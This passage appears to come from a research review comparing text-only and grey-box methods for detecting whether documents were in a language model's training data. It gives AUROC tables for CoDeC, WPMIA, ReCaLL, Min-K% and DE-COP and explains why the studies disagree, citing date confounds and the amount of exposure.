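Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal to the models' ability. A strong model already predicts most tokens of a familiar kind of text correctly, so extra documents change few predictions and the score depends on a small number of cases. A grey-box detector could still measure a token's probability rising from 0.90 to 0.95, even though the model's top choice stays the same. Running CoDeC on DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, would show how much of the problem comes from using only text.

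### Other reported wins for text-only probes

Niu and colleagues compared WPMIA, a text-only probe that estimates probabilities by repeatedly asking the model for the next word, with grey-box scores and other text-only probes. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over four models in the WikiMIA rows and over seven kinds of text with Pythia-6.9B in the MIMIR row.

| Test set | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | ReCaLL | WPMIA (text only) |
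|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 words | 0.650 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| WikiMIA, 64 words | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.746 | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| WikiMIA, 128 words | 0.671 | 0.716 | 0.766 | 0.844 | 0.817 |
| WikiMIA-25, Qwen3-8B | 0.591 | 0.568 | 0.627 | 0.910 | 0.659 |
| MIMIR, low-overlap version | 0.744 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.732 | 0.731 |

WPMIA easily beats loss and Min-K% on WikiMIA, but it uses prefixes of known members and non-members, which those two methods lack. ReCaLL is a closer match because it also uses known non-members. On WikiMIA the two are roughly equal. ReCaLL has a slightly higher average AUROC at every length, while WPMIA is ahead by about two percentage points at a 5% false-positive rate. On the newer WikiMIA-25 with Qwen3-8B, ReCaLL is far ahead.

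The WikiMIA figures are weak evidence of membership detection, because the set's members are old articles and its non-members are new ones. *Leak It* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.970 on it for a classifier that only counts words and never queries a model. The paper also tests two scores based on sampled text, and the classifier beat both, even on MIMIR, where it reached 0.646. On the version of MIMIR that Niu and colleagues used, the advantage over plain loss disappears.

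The DE-COP quiz, which asks a model to pick an original passage from among three paraphrases, also reportedly outperformed perplexity and Min-K%. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested it on 165 books, using about 34 passages from each. The model answered every question with the four options in all 24 orders, and its share of correct answers gave each book's score. The average AUROC over five models was 0.921 for DE-COP, 0.820 for perplexity and 0.840 for Min-K%.

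DE-COP's reported improvement of 9.6% is relative to Min-K%. Lower-casing, the best grey-box score in the comparison, averaged 0.900, only 0.021 below DE-COP. On GPT-3, lower-casing, Min-K% and perplexity all scored higher than DE-COP, although Duarte and colleagues ran the quiz on only 70 of the books to save money.

DE-COP also used more than the model's text in this comparison. Where a model's probabilities were available, Duarte and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D to correct for its preference for certain options. They estimated the correction from 30 other books that the models could not have seen.

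The books also differ by date, with the suspected members published before 2022 and the non-members in 2023 or later. Ninety of the titles came from BookMIA, another set on which blind classifiers do well. Duarte and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases of older books were easier to spot. Ten human readers did slightly better on the new books, so poor paraphrasing is an unlikely explanation. But many of the older books were bestsellers, which people often quote and discuss online, so a model may have seen their passages many times. When Janicki and colleagues later tested DE-COP on single passages from less widely copied texts, it performed close to chance.

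### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Difference between members and non-members | Exposure | Verdict on | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Random halves of each benchmark | 1 or 5 copies in fine-tuning | Items | Perplexity |
| Sela | Random | 1 to 10 copies, usually read three times | Items | Perplexity and Min-K% |
| Lau and colleagues, pretraining test | Date and kind of text | Pretraining | Datasets | CoDeC, with the text-only count close behind |
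| Lau and colleagues, randomised test | Random assignment of datasets | One pass of fine-tuning | Datasets | CoDeC |
| Lau and colleagues, randomised test | Random assignment of datasets | One pass of fine-tuning | Documents | Min-K% |
| Niu and colleagues, WikiMIA | Date | Pretraining | Passages | ReCaLL, about equal to WPMIA |
| Niu and colleagues, MIMIR | Training and test parts of the Pile, low overlap | Pretraining | Passages | Loss, by about 0.01 |
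| Duarte and colleagues | Date | Pretraining, often with many copies | Books | DE-COP, with some use of probabilities |

Much of the disagreement comes from which grey-box detector each comparison uses. Counting changed predictions and WPMIA both use other texts as context, which corrects for how predictable a text is. Loss and Min-K% don't, so comparing them with these probes tests the value of context as well as the value of probabilities. When both sides use context, the grey-box version has the higher average AUROC. CoDeC beat the count of changed predictions in all four of Lau's comparisons, and ReCaLL beat WPMIA on average on both WikiMIA and MIMIR. When neither side used context, loss also beat WPMIA's estimate of loss. These results fit the argument about sampled text, though the differences are sometimes tiny.

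The test data explains much of the rest. The large leads over loss and Min-K% all come from comparisons in which members and non-members also differed in date or type. When members and non-members were assigned at random, most of these leads disappeared or reversed. The exception is the simple count of correct tokens, which beat loss and Min-K%, but not CoDeC, on whole datasets after fine-tuning.

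The amount of exposure also matters, because a text-only probe works only if training has changed the model enough to alter what it writes. Five copies were enough for text overlap to perform nearly as well as perplexity on Mistral. In experiments by Hidayat and colleagues, ten training passes were enough for a text-only check to beat two grey-box tests on HellaSwag. Perplexity did hardly better than CDD in the reinforcement-learning experiments by Tao and colleagues because training had left no usable trace in the model's probabilities.
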